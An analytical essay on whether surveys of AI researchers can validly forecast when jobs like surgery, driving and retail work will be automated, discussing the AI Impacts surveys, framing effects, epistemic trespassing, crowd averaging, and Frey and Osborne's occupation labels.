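# Can AI researchers forecast the automation of work they do not know?

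## Automation forecasts and the people who make them

An automation forecast is an estimate of when machines will be able to do a kind of work that people now do. Several widely quoted ones come from surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and four colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 answered. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming truck drivers by 2027, retail workers by 2031 and surgeons by about 2053.

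A paper at a machine learning conference is evidence that its author knows machine learning, but not that the author has ever watched an operation or knows what a surgeon does when a vessel tears. So it is fair to ask what the survey's 2053 date for automating surgery is based on. Critics have objected that people who have never performed surgery cannot predict when it will be automated. Others reply that the date depends mostly on how fast machines improve, which AI researchers do know something about. Still others think forecasting is a separate skill that matters more than either kind of expertise.

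Grace and colleagues raised this question and gave two reasons for hope. Long-run progress in many technologies has been regular, so an expert who knows the trend can extend it. The average of many guesses is also usually more accurate than a guess picked at random. The first reason relies on knowledge of AI and the second on averaging, so neither requires forecasters to know what a job such as surgery involves.

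Task knowledge is knowing what a piece of work requires, where it goes wrong and what counts as doing it well. AI knowledge is knowing what AI systems and robots can do now and how fast that is changing. Practitioners, the people who do the work, such as surgeons or translators, have plenty of task knowledge but often not much AI knowledge. Most of the 352 researchers presumably had plenty of AI knowledge but not much task knowledge when they made forecasts about surgery. An outsider forecast is one made with AI knowledge but no task knowledge.

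It also matters whether a forecast is about a task or an occupation. One item in the surveys is folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. Folding is only one task in that employee's occupation, which also includes serving customers, watching for thieves and other work. A machine could fold perfectly without replacing the employee. Forecasting the end of the job therefore requires task knowledge, including some idea of what else the employee does.

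Technical feasibility is whether a machine could do the work, regardless of whether people choose to use it, while adoption is whether people do use machines for the work, given cost, law and preference. A hospital might leave a capable surgical robot unused for decades because patients dislike it, and that would not count against a forecast of feasibility. The distinction is easily lost. The data firm HolonIQ (2023), in *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated…?*, charted answers from the 2022 survey, which put the chance of full automation within 50 years at 90% for truck drivers, 80% for retail salespeople and about half for surgeons. The note beside the chart says that half of surgeon roles may be automated, but a 50% chance that machines could do the whole of a surgeon's job is a different claim from half of all surgeons being replaced.

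### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts has published three waves of its survey, with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the later two and appeared in a journal in October 2025. The 2022 wave went to a random half of the people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, and drew 738 responses. For the 2023 wave, the team expanded the survey to six publication venues, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses, 15% of the working email addresses. The survey assigned most questions at random, so only some respondents saw the ones about occupations. In 2023, 774 gave usable answers on full automation. The survey's respondents do not forecast for a living, and only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive.

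In a methodology *FAQ* that AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025, Grace wrote that she had run a fourth wave of the survey in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. AI Impacts does not appear to have published them since, so the 2023 answers are still the latest available in the series. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters, which gave its views on timelines in April and May 2026. Because the panel is a mixed group and answered different questions, its answers cannot simply extend the AI Impacts series.

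A task counted as "feasible" if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. In the occupation questions, a job counted as fully automatable once machines could do it without help, "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to leave aside anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

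Because of the word "cheaply", a robot surgeon that matched the best humans at ten times the price would pass the test for tasks but fail the one for occupations. The answer to the surgeon question therefore depends partly on economics, even though the question officially excludes adoption.

The team asked about timing in two ways, and each respondent met only one of them. In the fixed-probabilities version, as the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) shows, people gave the number of years until a small chance (10%), a roughly even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%). In the fixed-years version they gave the probability that the thing would be possible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Logically these are two routes to the same curve. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers from the first wave:

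| Occupation | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% | 10% |

Grace's team randomly split the researchers it recruited into two groups and asked each, in different wording, when surgeons' work would be automated. Researchers who had to name a date gave a median of 2046, while those who had to name a probability did not reach 50% until 2066. The wording alone therefore shifted the forecast by twenty years. The team produced the published date of 2053 by fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaging the curves across both groups.

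The effect persisted in the 2023 data, which Tom Adamczewski re-analysed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). His example is the retail salesperson. The median answer among people who gave probabilities was a 50% chance of automation by 2043. Among those who gave dates, 2043 would have been a late answer, at about the 85th percentile.

The forecast dates change with the wording of the question, but the order of the jobs is fairly stable, at least within one wave of the survey. In every column of the 2016 table, truck driver comes first, followed by retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher.

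Forecasts also differed by where respondents took their first degree. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to replace retail salespeople in 10 years and surgeons in about 31, while those who had studied in North America expected 20 and 41 years. The two groups' forecasts for truck drivers were less than half a year apart. All the respondents had shown knowledge of AI by publishing a paper at a top conference, but they still did not agree about retail work.

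Grace and colleagues plotted the dates for the four occupations in the later waves without stating the years, but the 2023 chart lists its milestones in order of date, which gives approximate dates. Truck driver falls between two tasks that the researchers surveyed put 12 years away, so at about 2035. Retail salesperson seems to come slightly earlier, which reverses the 2016 order. Surgeon and AI researcher both come after 2047. Grace and colleagues found that the dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons had moved later since the 2016 survey, while the date for AI researchers had moved earlier. The date for truck drivers moved about eight years later in the seven years between the surveys.

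Between 2022 and 2023, a year of rapid AI progress that included the launch of ChatGPT, forecasts again became much earlier, though not equally for all jobs. Among people who named dates, the average forecast, excluding extreme answers, fell by about 22 years for the job of AI researcher, 6 for surgeon and 3.5 for retail salesperson. It hardly changed for truck driver.

AI researcher is the only one of the four jobs that the respondents do themselves, and in 2016 they expected it to be automated last. When the 2023 survey asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. People who know a job from the inside may see difficulties that outsiders miss, or they may overestimate how hard their own work is. Survey answers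 alone can't settle which explanation is right, but if outsiders generally miss difficulties, the 2053 forecast for surgeons is too early.

### Two questions that ought to have one answer

Besides single jobs, the researchers dated the end point of automation, and the team put that question in two forms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, in the sense given above. Different respondents, chosen at random, got each question. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

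| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is made of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. On the plain meaning of the words, FAOL cannot come after HLMI, and it might come a little before, since some human tasks are not part of any job. Yet the 2023 answers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI. Surgery shows the same inconsistency. The combined 2023 forecast has machines beating people at all tasks by 2047 but taking over surgery some time later.

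The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in the raw answers, so it does not come from the curve fitting. In the 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, among people who named a date, the median date for an even chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL. People who gave probabilities of arrival within 20 years said 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. In 2016 the corresponding answers were 10% and 0.01%, a thousandfold difference.

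Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they list some differences between the question blocks. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference seems too small to explain a seventy-year gap, unless respondents expect a catastrophe. In the article's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) drew on their experience of testing the questions and suggested that some people may have thought that "occupations" included physical work but "tasks" did not, or may have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instruction.

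The remaining difference bears more directly on outsider forecasts. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four particular jobs, including surgeon and shop assistant, would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last. This may have made the automation of "all of them" much harder to imagine than "every task" was for people who answered the HLMI question without first considering particular jobs. If so, a few minutes' thought about concrete work moved the forecast by decades. This is a guess, because the survey did not include a version with the job questions before the HLMI question.

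Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. He pools them because readers will remember one number, and at present they choose it selectively. Of seven articles he found that quoted either figure from the 2023 survey, six gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL. The pooled date is fairer to the respondents than the HLMI date of 2047. But pooling works well when errors are random, and the two answers have differed in the same direction in all three waves. Nobody knows which answer is closer to the truth, or whether the truth lies between them.

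### What "valid" could mean

People who call these forecasts valid, or worthless, may have quite different standards in mind.

One standard is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The 2053 date for surgeons is a 50% date, so the absence of robot surgeons in 2054 would not refute it. Testing calibration requires many milestones, about half of which should have arrived by their 50% dates. The framing effect already counts against the forecasters' calibration, because if the dates from one version of the question turned out to be calibrated, the later dates from the other version could not be.

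Discrimination means giving earlier dates, or higher probabilities, to what happens first. Suppose someone forecasts automation in 2080 for truck drivers, 2090 for retail salespeople and 2150 for surgeons, and the true years turn out to be 2035, 2040 and 2060. Every date is wrong by decades, but the order is right, so a government could still have used the list to decide which workers to retrain first. Conversely, someone who knows that about 30% of such milestones arrive within ten years, and gives each of them a 30% chance, will be calibrated, but their forecasts will be useless for telling surgeons from drivers.

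"Valid" may also mean better than the available alternative. Grace defends the surveys in roughly this way in the *FAQ*. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. But policy rests on some guess about the future anyway, and she argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. By this standard, whether the forecasts are valid depends on what they are compared with. Researchers might predict the automation of surgery better than a minister relying on a hunch, but worse than surgeons, a trend line or practised forecasters.

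The usual way to put a number on all this is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Take the 2016 researchers' median chances for 20 years ahead, and suppose that by 2036 machines can do the truck driver's job but not the surgeon's:

- Truck driver, forecast 75%, happened: (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625
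- Surgeon, forecast 20%, did not happen: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04

The score is the average, about 0.05. If surgery were automated and driving were not, the same forecasts would score 0.60. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who scores worse than 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score, and the scores of two groups are directly comparable if they answer the same questions.

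Checking the forecasts requires outcomes, and most of the dates forecast for surgeons are still far off. But in 2016 the researchers also expected 20 of the 32 narrower tasks on their list to be feasible within ten years. That period has ended, so those forecasts can now be checked.

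## The case that outsiders' forecasts tell us nothing

Some critics of the 2016 survey objected to its forecasts without waiting for outcomes. Respondents had predicted that machines would match surgeons in about 35 years and AI researchers in more than 85. *More on artificial intelligence in medicine and surgery* (2017), by a surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel, points out that AI researchers had supplied both numbers. The blogger guessed that surgeons would swap them, giving surgery more than 85 years and AI research 35. A machine had by then beaten the world's best Go player, but Go lends itself to mathematical analysis in a way that removing part of a pancreas does not.

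Nobody had asked any surgeons, so the swap is a guess, and partly a joke. If the guess is right and people judge their own job best, the survey's date for surgery is fifty years too early, but if people overrate the difficulty of their own job, the date is fine.

Peter Bloem, an AI researcher, replied under the post with a reason other than vanity for the researchers' ordering. He argued that once machines do AI research better than people, they will build better machines, and the remaining jobs will be automated almost at once. AI research should therefore come last, or tie for last. If he is right, the surgeons' imagined answers make little sense, because they imply fifty years in which machines outdo every AI researcher but cannot perform surgery. But Bloem did not defend the 35 years. He thought the hardest part of surgery for a machine was probably responding to situations it had never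 seen, and he called predictions about reaching human performance "fairly useless speculation".

### The argument in steps

The objection behind the joke runs like this:

1. When machines will be able to do a task depends on what the task requires and on what machines can do.
2. AI researchers know what machines can do, but not what the task requires.
3. Their errors about what the task requires run in one direction, because work looks easier from outside than it is.
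4. So their dates carry no information about when machines will do the task.

An invented scale illustrates the opening premise. Suppose surgery requires a skill level of 100, and the best machines are at 40 and gain 2 points a year. Surgery is then 30 years away. A researcher who has the 40 and the 2 exactly right, but thinks surgery requires only 80, will say 20 years. If machines gained only 1 point a year, the same misjudgement would make the forecast 20 years too early instead of 10. A forecast can therefore be wrong even when the researcher knows AI perfectly, and the same mistake about the task causes a larger error when progress is slower.

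The scale obscures the fact that engineers can change what a task demands. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, give the example of Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot maker that Amazon bought in 2012. Navigating a warehouse is a hard perception problem for a robot, and Kiva avoided it by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. A warehouse worker could have perfectly described a navigation difficulty that the engineers were about to remove. Practitioners know what the work requires as people do it now, which is a large part, but not all, of what premise 1 calls for.

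Premise 2, that researchers do not know the task, is truer of some tasks than others. Researchers fold their own laundry and most presumably drive, but very few have performed surgery. They can also read about a job, and the OECD has run pilot studies with computer scientists to examine whether reading is enough.

The claim about direction (premise 3) has a plausible mechanism. A visitor to an operating theatre mostly sees operations that go to plan, while the surgeon remembers the ones that did not. Bloem's unfamiliar situations are the part of the job least likely to appear in a short description. But a plausible mechanism does not establish the claim, and other mechanisms could bias forecasts differently. In *Do AI Experts Exist?* (2017), Peter, an investor who blogs under his first name, looked at the long gap between the survey's dates for all tasks and for all jobs. He suspected that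 researchers shade their answers to suit funders, who like to hear that the field's problems are solvable within a career, and voters, who like to hear that mass unemployment is a matter for the next generation. Such a bias would make dates for capabilities too early and dates for job losses too late. Peter noted a difficulty with this explanation, which is that experienced researchers, who have less of their careers left, gave later dates for human-level AI than newcomers did.

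### Epistemic trespassing

Philosophers make a more general version of this complaint. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) is named for what experts do when they pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. Its best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C would treat cancer.

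Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Job titles and prizes are not part of the definition. Many questions, though, belong to more than one field. He calls a question "hybridized" if answering it requires evidence, skills for weighing evidence, or both from at least two fields.

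A forecast of when surgery will be automated depends partly on how often a patient's anatomy departs from the textbook and what happens when it does, which takes surgical training to judge. It also depends on how reliably a robot can grip wet tissue and how quickly that is improving, which takes training in robotics to judge. A machine learning researcher who names a year has only half the evidence and half the skills that the forecast requires.

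People who notice that they are in this position have, according to Ballantyne, a reason to lower their confidence, unless they can offer a defence. He considers three defences and thinks trespassers can rarely use any of them:

- **The other field has nothing relevant to add.** This works against astrology. Nobody could seriously say it of surgery.
- **Evidence from one's own field settles the question.** AI researchers can hardly say this while they disagree with each other by decades.
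- **One's skills carry over to the other field.** This is the defence he expects to hear most, and he answers it from psychology.

Skills do carry over between similar situations. In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target with a BB gun. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. Skills carry over less well when the situations differ more. In a 1991 study, historians and high school students interpreted documents from the American Revolution. Historians of America did best, then historians of other subjects, then the students. General training in history helped, but it did not replace knowledge of the period. Ballantyne's test for anyone who says their skills have carried over is a track record in the new field, just as a classical pianist who claims to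 play jazz should play some. Even a researcher whose skills did carry over to surgery would lack the surgical evidence.

Ballantyne accepts several ways for an expert to answer questions in another field. The expert can learn that field, as the philosopher Al Mele did with the neuroscience of free will, or keep to a narrower question. The expert can also make a conditional claim, for example that machines will manage surgery by 2045 if it requires no more than a certain level of dexterity, and leave someone else to judge whether the condition holds. Finally, the expert can work with a colleague from the other field who checks the answer, which Ballantyne compares to a right of way across private land. A questionnaire that a researcher fills in alone, with a blank for the year, allows none of these.

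Ballantyne's argument weakens the surveys less than it seems to. It concerns confident opinions, and he says that looking into another field's questions can be quite proper. A respondent who gives surgery a 20% chance of being automated within 20 years and a 50% chance within 50 is not confident in the way Pauling was. Ballantyne also leaves open how far a trespasser should lower their confidence. Applied to a survey, his advice would be to spread the probabilities over more years rather than discard the answers.

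A stronger objection is that crossing a boundary may not be suspicious at all, because fields overlap and competence in one often brings some competence in its neighbour. An anaesthetist who has sat through two thousand operations is not a surgeon, but she knows enough to say when a surgeon's account of one is wrong. Similarly, an engineer who has spent ten years building surgical robots alongside surgeons has a good deal of task knowledge of surgery, while a specialist in machine translation has almost none. Both might publish at the same conference and get the same survey. If this overlap matters, premise 2 is true of some respondents and false of others, and averaging all their forecasts together hides which is which.

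Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* argues that communities of experts mostly certify themselves, so a group can occupy a subject without knowing much about it and then call its critics trespassers. The post adds that outsiders bring benefits that Ballantyne leaves out. In one study it cites, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make workers more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' fields than for its own. This is good evidence about inventing solutions but weaker evidence about forecasting, because a novel forecast is useful only if it is correct.

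The point about ownership matters for automation because surgeons do not own the question of when surgery will be automated either. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve but typically lacks the competence to say whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs. Similarly, a surgeon who says "85 years" is judging the future of robotics, which is outside surgery. If we rejected forecasts from people who judge matters outside their field, we would have to reject everyone's, including surgeons'.

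Some philosophers object to how trespassers use their authority. DiPaolo (2022) holds that an explanation of why trespassing is wrong should depend on the trespasser being an expert. If the wrong is an abuse of authority, it lies in using a reputation from one field to win belief in another. The survey's respondents hardly fit that description, since they answered a stranger's questions and claimed no knowledge of surgery. *Pseudoexpertise* makes a similar distinction. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, it argues, can trespass by commenting on philosophy without claiming to be an expert in it. On this view, the people to criticise are those who put "experts predict" above the respondents' guesses. But whether anyone is to blame for a forecast does not determine whether it is accurate.

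### Why a thousand researchers may be no better than a hundred

The surveys combine hundreds of people's guesses about surgery, which cancels some errors but not the kind alleged here.

Suppose each forecast equals the true date plus two errors. One is a shared bias of b years, the same for everybody. The other is noise, which differs from person to person, averages zero and has variance s². Averaging n forecasts leaves the bias as it was and divides the variance of the noise by n, provided that people's noise is independent. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

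b² + s²/n

With a shared bias of 10 years and noise with a standard deviation of 30 years, it comes out as follows:

| Forecasters (n) | From bias (b²) | From noise (s²/n) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 100.9 |

Surveying the first hundred researchers is well worth doing, but adding nine hundred more barely improves the forecast, because by then nearly all the error is bias. The larger sample does make the forecast look more reliable. With a thousand answers, the usual 95% confidence interval extends less than two years either side of the average, even though the average is ten years off. The interval measures how much the result would change with a different sample of researchers, so it doesn't account for any mistake they all share.

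del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, make the same point about crowds in general and give an identity that shows where the benefit of averaging comes from. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Take three people who say 2040, 2050 and 2060 when the truth is 2070. Their squared errors are 900, 400 and 100, which average about 467. The variance of their answers is about 67. The difference is 400, and indeed their average, 2050, is 20 years out. Disagreement has helped a little. It would have helped much more if somebody had said 2090.

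The 2016 survey suggests that a shared bias of ten years is realistic, since its two wordings produced 50% dates for surgeons that were twenty years apart. Whatever the right date is, at least one of the two groups was off by ten years or more, for a reason its members shared. A shared misunderstanding of surgery would add to that error, or might offset it.

By the same formula, however, the survey is a better guide than one well-informed practitioner. A surgeon with no bias but as much noise as any researcher would have an expected squared error of 900, about nine times that of the thousand biased researchers. Averaging the independent answers of nine such surgeons would reduce the error to 100, slightly below the survey's. Under these assumptions, a few people without the shared bias can forecast as accurately as a very large number of people who have it.

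Surgeons may have a shared bias too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues discuss a study in which workers rated how well machine learning could do particular tasks, and warn that workers may misjudge the prospects because they fear for their jobs or do not know what AI can do.

### Seventy labels and 702 jobs

The best-known figure in the automation debate rests on outsiders' judgments. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. The estimate covers 702 occupations, but people judged only 70 of them.

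Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. With a group of machine learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop in Oxford's engineering department, they marked 70 occupations as automatable or not by "eyeballing" the descriptions, as they put it. They asked whether state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could perform the job's tasks. They marked a job as automatable only if they thought *all* its tasks were, and they kept to the jobs they felt most confident about. The result was 37 automatable jobs, including cashiers, taxi drivers and paralegals, and 33 that were not, including surgeons, clergy and economists.

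An algorithm then extended these judgments to the other 632 jobs. O\*NET scores every occupation on nine traits that Frey and Osborne considered obstacles to automation, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The algorithm learned which combinations of scores went with a 1 or a 0, and gave each of the 702 jobs a probability. Jobs above 0.7 counted as high risk.

To check the method, Frey and Osborne trained the algorithm on half of the labelled jobs and had it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. The algorithm scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This means that, given a random pair of jobs, one labelled automatable and one not, it would give the automatable job the higher probability about nine times in ten.

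That impressive score measures only agreement with the labels. Suppose the labellers had consistently underestimated how much judgment a certain type of clerical work takes. The algorithm would have learned the mistake from the labelled half, scored well by repeating it in the other half, and applied it to every similar job among the 702. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly object that nothing shows whether the classifier sorted the occupations correctly.

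Frey and Osborne treated their labels as noisy and let the algorithm override any that did not fit the pattern. They had labelled waiters and housekeeping cleaners as not automatable, but the algorithm gave them probabilities of 0.94 and 0.69. It gave surveyors, whom they had labelled as automatable, 0.38. This procedure can correct isolated errors in the labels, as averaging does with forecasts, but not an error that runs through all of them, because such an error is part of the pattern. It is also not obvious that the algorithm was right about waiters and the labellers wrong. Someone who had waited tables might have been better able to judge.

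The labellers in Oxford were not completely ignorant of the work, though, because O\*NET gave them written information about the tasks, much of it from surveys of the people in each occupation.

### Other outsiders, same jobs

In early 2017 the AI researcher Toby Walsh gave the same 70 occupations to much larger groups, with a link to a description of each one. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports how many each group thought were at risk within two decades:

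| Group | People | Mean number at risk, of 70 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 |

Frey and Osborne's group had marked 37, so their labels look like the public's answers, not the wider AI field's. The match with the public is less striking than it seems, because Walsh found his non-experts among readers of an article on the website The Conversation that had just told them about Frey and Osborne's report.

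These results fit poorly with the claim that outsiders underestimate how hard work is. People who knew more about AI called fewer jobs automatable. If not knowing a job makes people underestimate its difficulty, knowing about AI seems to push their forecasts the other way, so AI researchers could be biased in either direction or not at all.

Walsh's survey results also give the critics some support. Across all of Walsh's respondents, those who expected human-level AI later typically rated fewer jobs as at risk. Their judgments about bus drivers and tax examiners may therefore partly have reflected a general opinion about the speed of AI, as one would expect from people who know little about the particular jobs. The two groups of experts agreed closely, but both lacked task knowledge for most of the list, so their agreement does not rule out a shared mistake. Walsh did not survey any group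 of people who do the 70 jobs.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of language models and work, has the same gap. It estimated that about 19% of American workers have at least half of their tasks exposed to language models. A task counted as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could halve the time it takes without loss of quality. The study did not forecast when tasks would be affected. The ratings came from people who knew the technology well, namely the researchers themselves, most of them at OpenAI, and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models.

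The team wrote that its group of raters was "not occupationally diverse", that this might bias their judgments about unfamiliar work, and that good labels would need people who do the jobs or at least know them in depth. The raters mostly could not see which occupation an activity belonged to. Online merchants and the casino staff who cash cheques both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but only the merchants do it entirely on a computer. The ratings also gave barbers a fairly high exposure.

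Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the tasks, and on their main measure its ratings matched the humans' about two-thirds of the time. This agreement does little to answer the objection, because the team had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to make its ratings agree better with a sample of human labels. Any systematic errors in those labels could therefore have carried over into GPT-4's ratings.

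### No information, or poor information

The critics' argument supports two conclusions that people often confuse. The strong one is that outsiders' forecast dates carry no information, so learning them would give no one a reason to change their mind about anything. The weak one is that the dates are biased and noisy, so readers should correct them if possible and trust them less than their precision suggests.

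The weak conclusion follows if the date of automation depends partly on what the task requires, researchers know those requirements imperfectly, and some of their errors are shared. We don't need to know the direction of the errors. Frey and Osborne's untested labels and the admission by Eloundou and colleagues make these conditions easy to believe, and the effect of the survey's wording shows that shared errors of a decade or more do occur.

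Showing that outsiders' forecasts tell us nothing would take much more, and the premise that their errors run in one direction counts against that conclusion. If researchers put every job 15 years too early, their forecasts of 2027 for truck drivers and 2053 for surgeons should be 2042 and 2068, but drivers still come 26 years before surgeons. A constant bias harms calibration without affecting how well the forecasts distinguish jobs that will be automated sooner from those that will be automated later. To get the order of these two jobs wrong, researchers would have to underestimate the time needed to automate driving by over 26 years more than they underestimate it for surgery.

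The strong conclusion requires that researchers' ideas of how hard different tasks are be unrelated to how hard the tasks are for machines. Ignorance of surgery does not by itself imply that. A person who has never held a scalpel still knows that patients bleed, that their anatomy varies and that some mistakes are irreversible. The conclusion also requires that knowing the pace of AI progress doesn't help predict the dates, which contradicts premise 1.

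Even Peter, whose title asks whether AI experts exist, ended up closer to the weak conclusion. Before reading the survey, he was 90% sure that human-level AI was 10 to 300 years away. Afterwards, he widened the range to 8 to 400 years.

We could distinguish the two claims by shuffling the researchers' dates for a list of tasks, so that each task gets another task's date, and comparing both sets of dates with what happens. If the strong claim is true, the shuffled dates should on average be as accurate as the originals.

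## The case that knowing AI matters more than knowing the task

Surgeons know how hard surgery is for people, but forecasting its automation depends on how hard it is for machines. Those who put AI knowledge first think these two kinds of difficulty are largely unrelated. If they are right, a surgeon's training is little help in predicting when surgery will be automated, and someone who has never seen an operation but knows how fast machines are improving may have more useful knowledge.

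### Hard for people, hard for machines

Peter Bloem, the AI researcher who replied under Skeptical Scalpel's post, thought surgery was definitely harder than AI research for a person to learn, but he was less sure about a machine. Surgery is hard for people largely because it demands memory, motor control and vision, which researchers had at least begun to reproduce in simpler forms. AI research depends on creativity, reasoning and planning, which researchers understood far less, but it requires no steady hand and takes place entirely inside a computer.

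The best-known version of this point is Moravec's paradox. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at marking out each cat in a photograph.

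Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, but very little time to work on abstract thought. Erdil adds that people misjudge difficulty because they tend to call a task hard when the best people are far better at it than ordinary people. Chess looks hard because few people play it well, while grasping a cup looks easy because nearly everyone can do it. His rough forecasting rule is that the wider the gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, the earlier machines should take over the task. He therefore expects the abstract parts of research, including AI research, to be automated early, and the work of surgeons, plumbers and car mechanics later.

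That order is the reverse of the one Bloem and the 2016 survey gave, and the same as the one the surgeon jokingly attributed to surgeons. So people who know AI do not all reach the same list when they reason about what is hard for machines.

Moravec's paradox may be largely a product of selective attention. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, or the opposite, such as searching the web. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each kind. Human and machine difficulty are uncorrelated across all 100, but perfectly negatively correlated across the 50 of the kinds researchers usually discuss.

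The case for AI knowledge doesn't require human and machine difficulty to be negatively correlated, only that they are "not particularly aligned at all", as *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* claims. If so, a surgeon can't tell much about when machines will do her job from how hard it feels. But she also knows what happens during operations, which a roboticist could use. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt practitioners' predicted dates for automation than to doubt what they know about the work.

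### Translation without translators

A second argument comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the same pattern has recurred for 70 years. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first and then stops helping. The breakthrough comes from people who rely on general methods (search and learning) and on the falling price of computation. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 won by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

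Translation is the case closest to the surveys' questions because it is a profession. Early systems used dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand. Franz Och, who led Google's translation research, said in Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that after the code-breaking successes of the Second World War, people expected to solve translation in five years.

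*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) argued that machines could not translate well without human help. Its example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a child who finds his toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel held that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out, since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that machines could not acquire it.

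The next method came from outside. In the late 1980s a speech recognition group at IBM got hold of the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, in English and French. As Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Twenty Years of Bitext*, tell it, they started on the French half while their boss, Fred Jelinek, was on holiday. None of the group spoke French when the work began, according to Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. For a French sentence F, their program looked for the English sentence E that made this product largest:

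P(F | E) × P(E)

The first factor is the probability of the French sentence, given that the speaker meant E. The program estimated it from the parliament's paired sentences. The second is the probability of E as a piece of English, which the program estimated by counting three-word sequences in English text. Neither estimate needs a rule of French grammar. A reviewer who rejected the group's first results in 1988 wrote that "The crude force of computers is not science."

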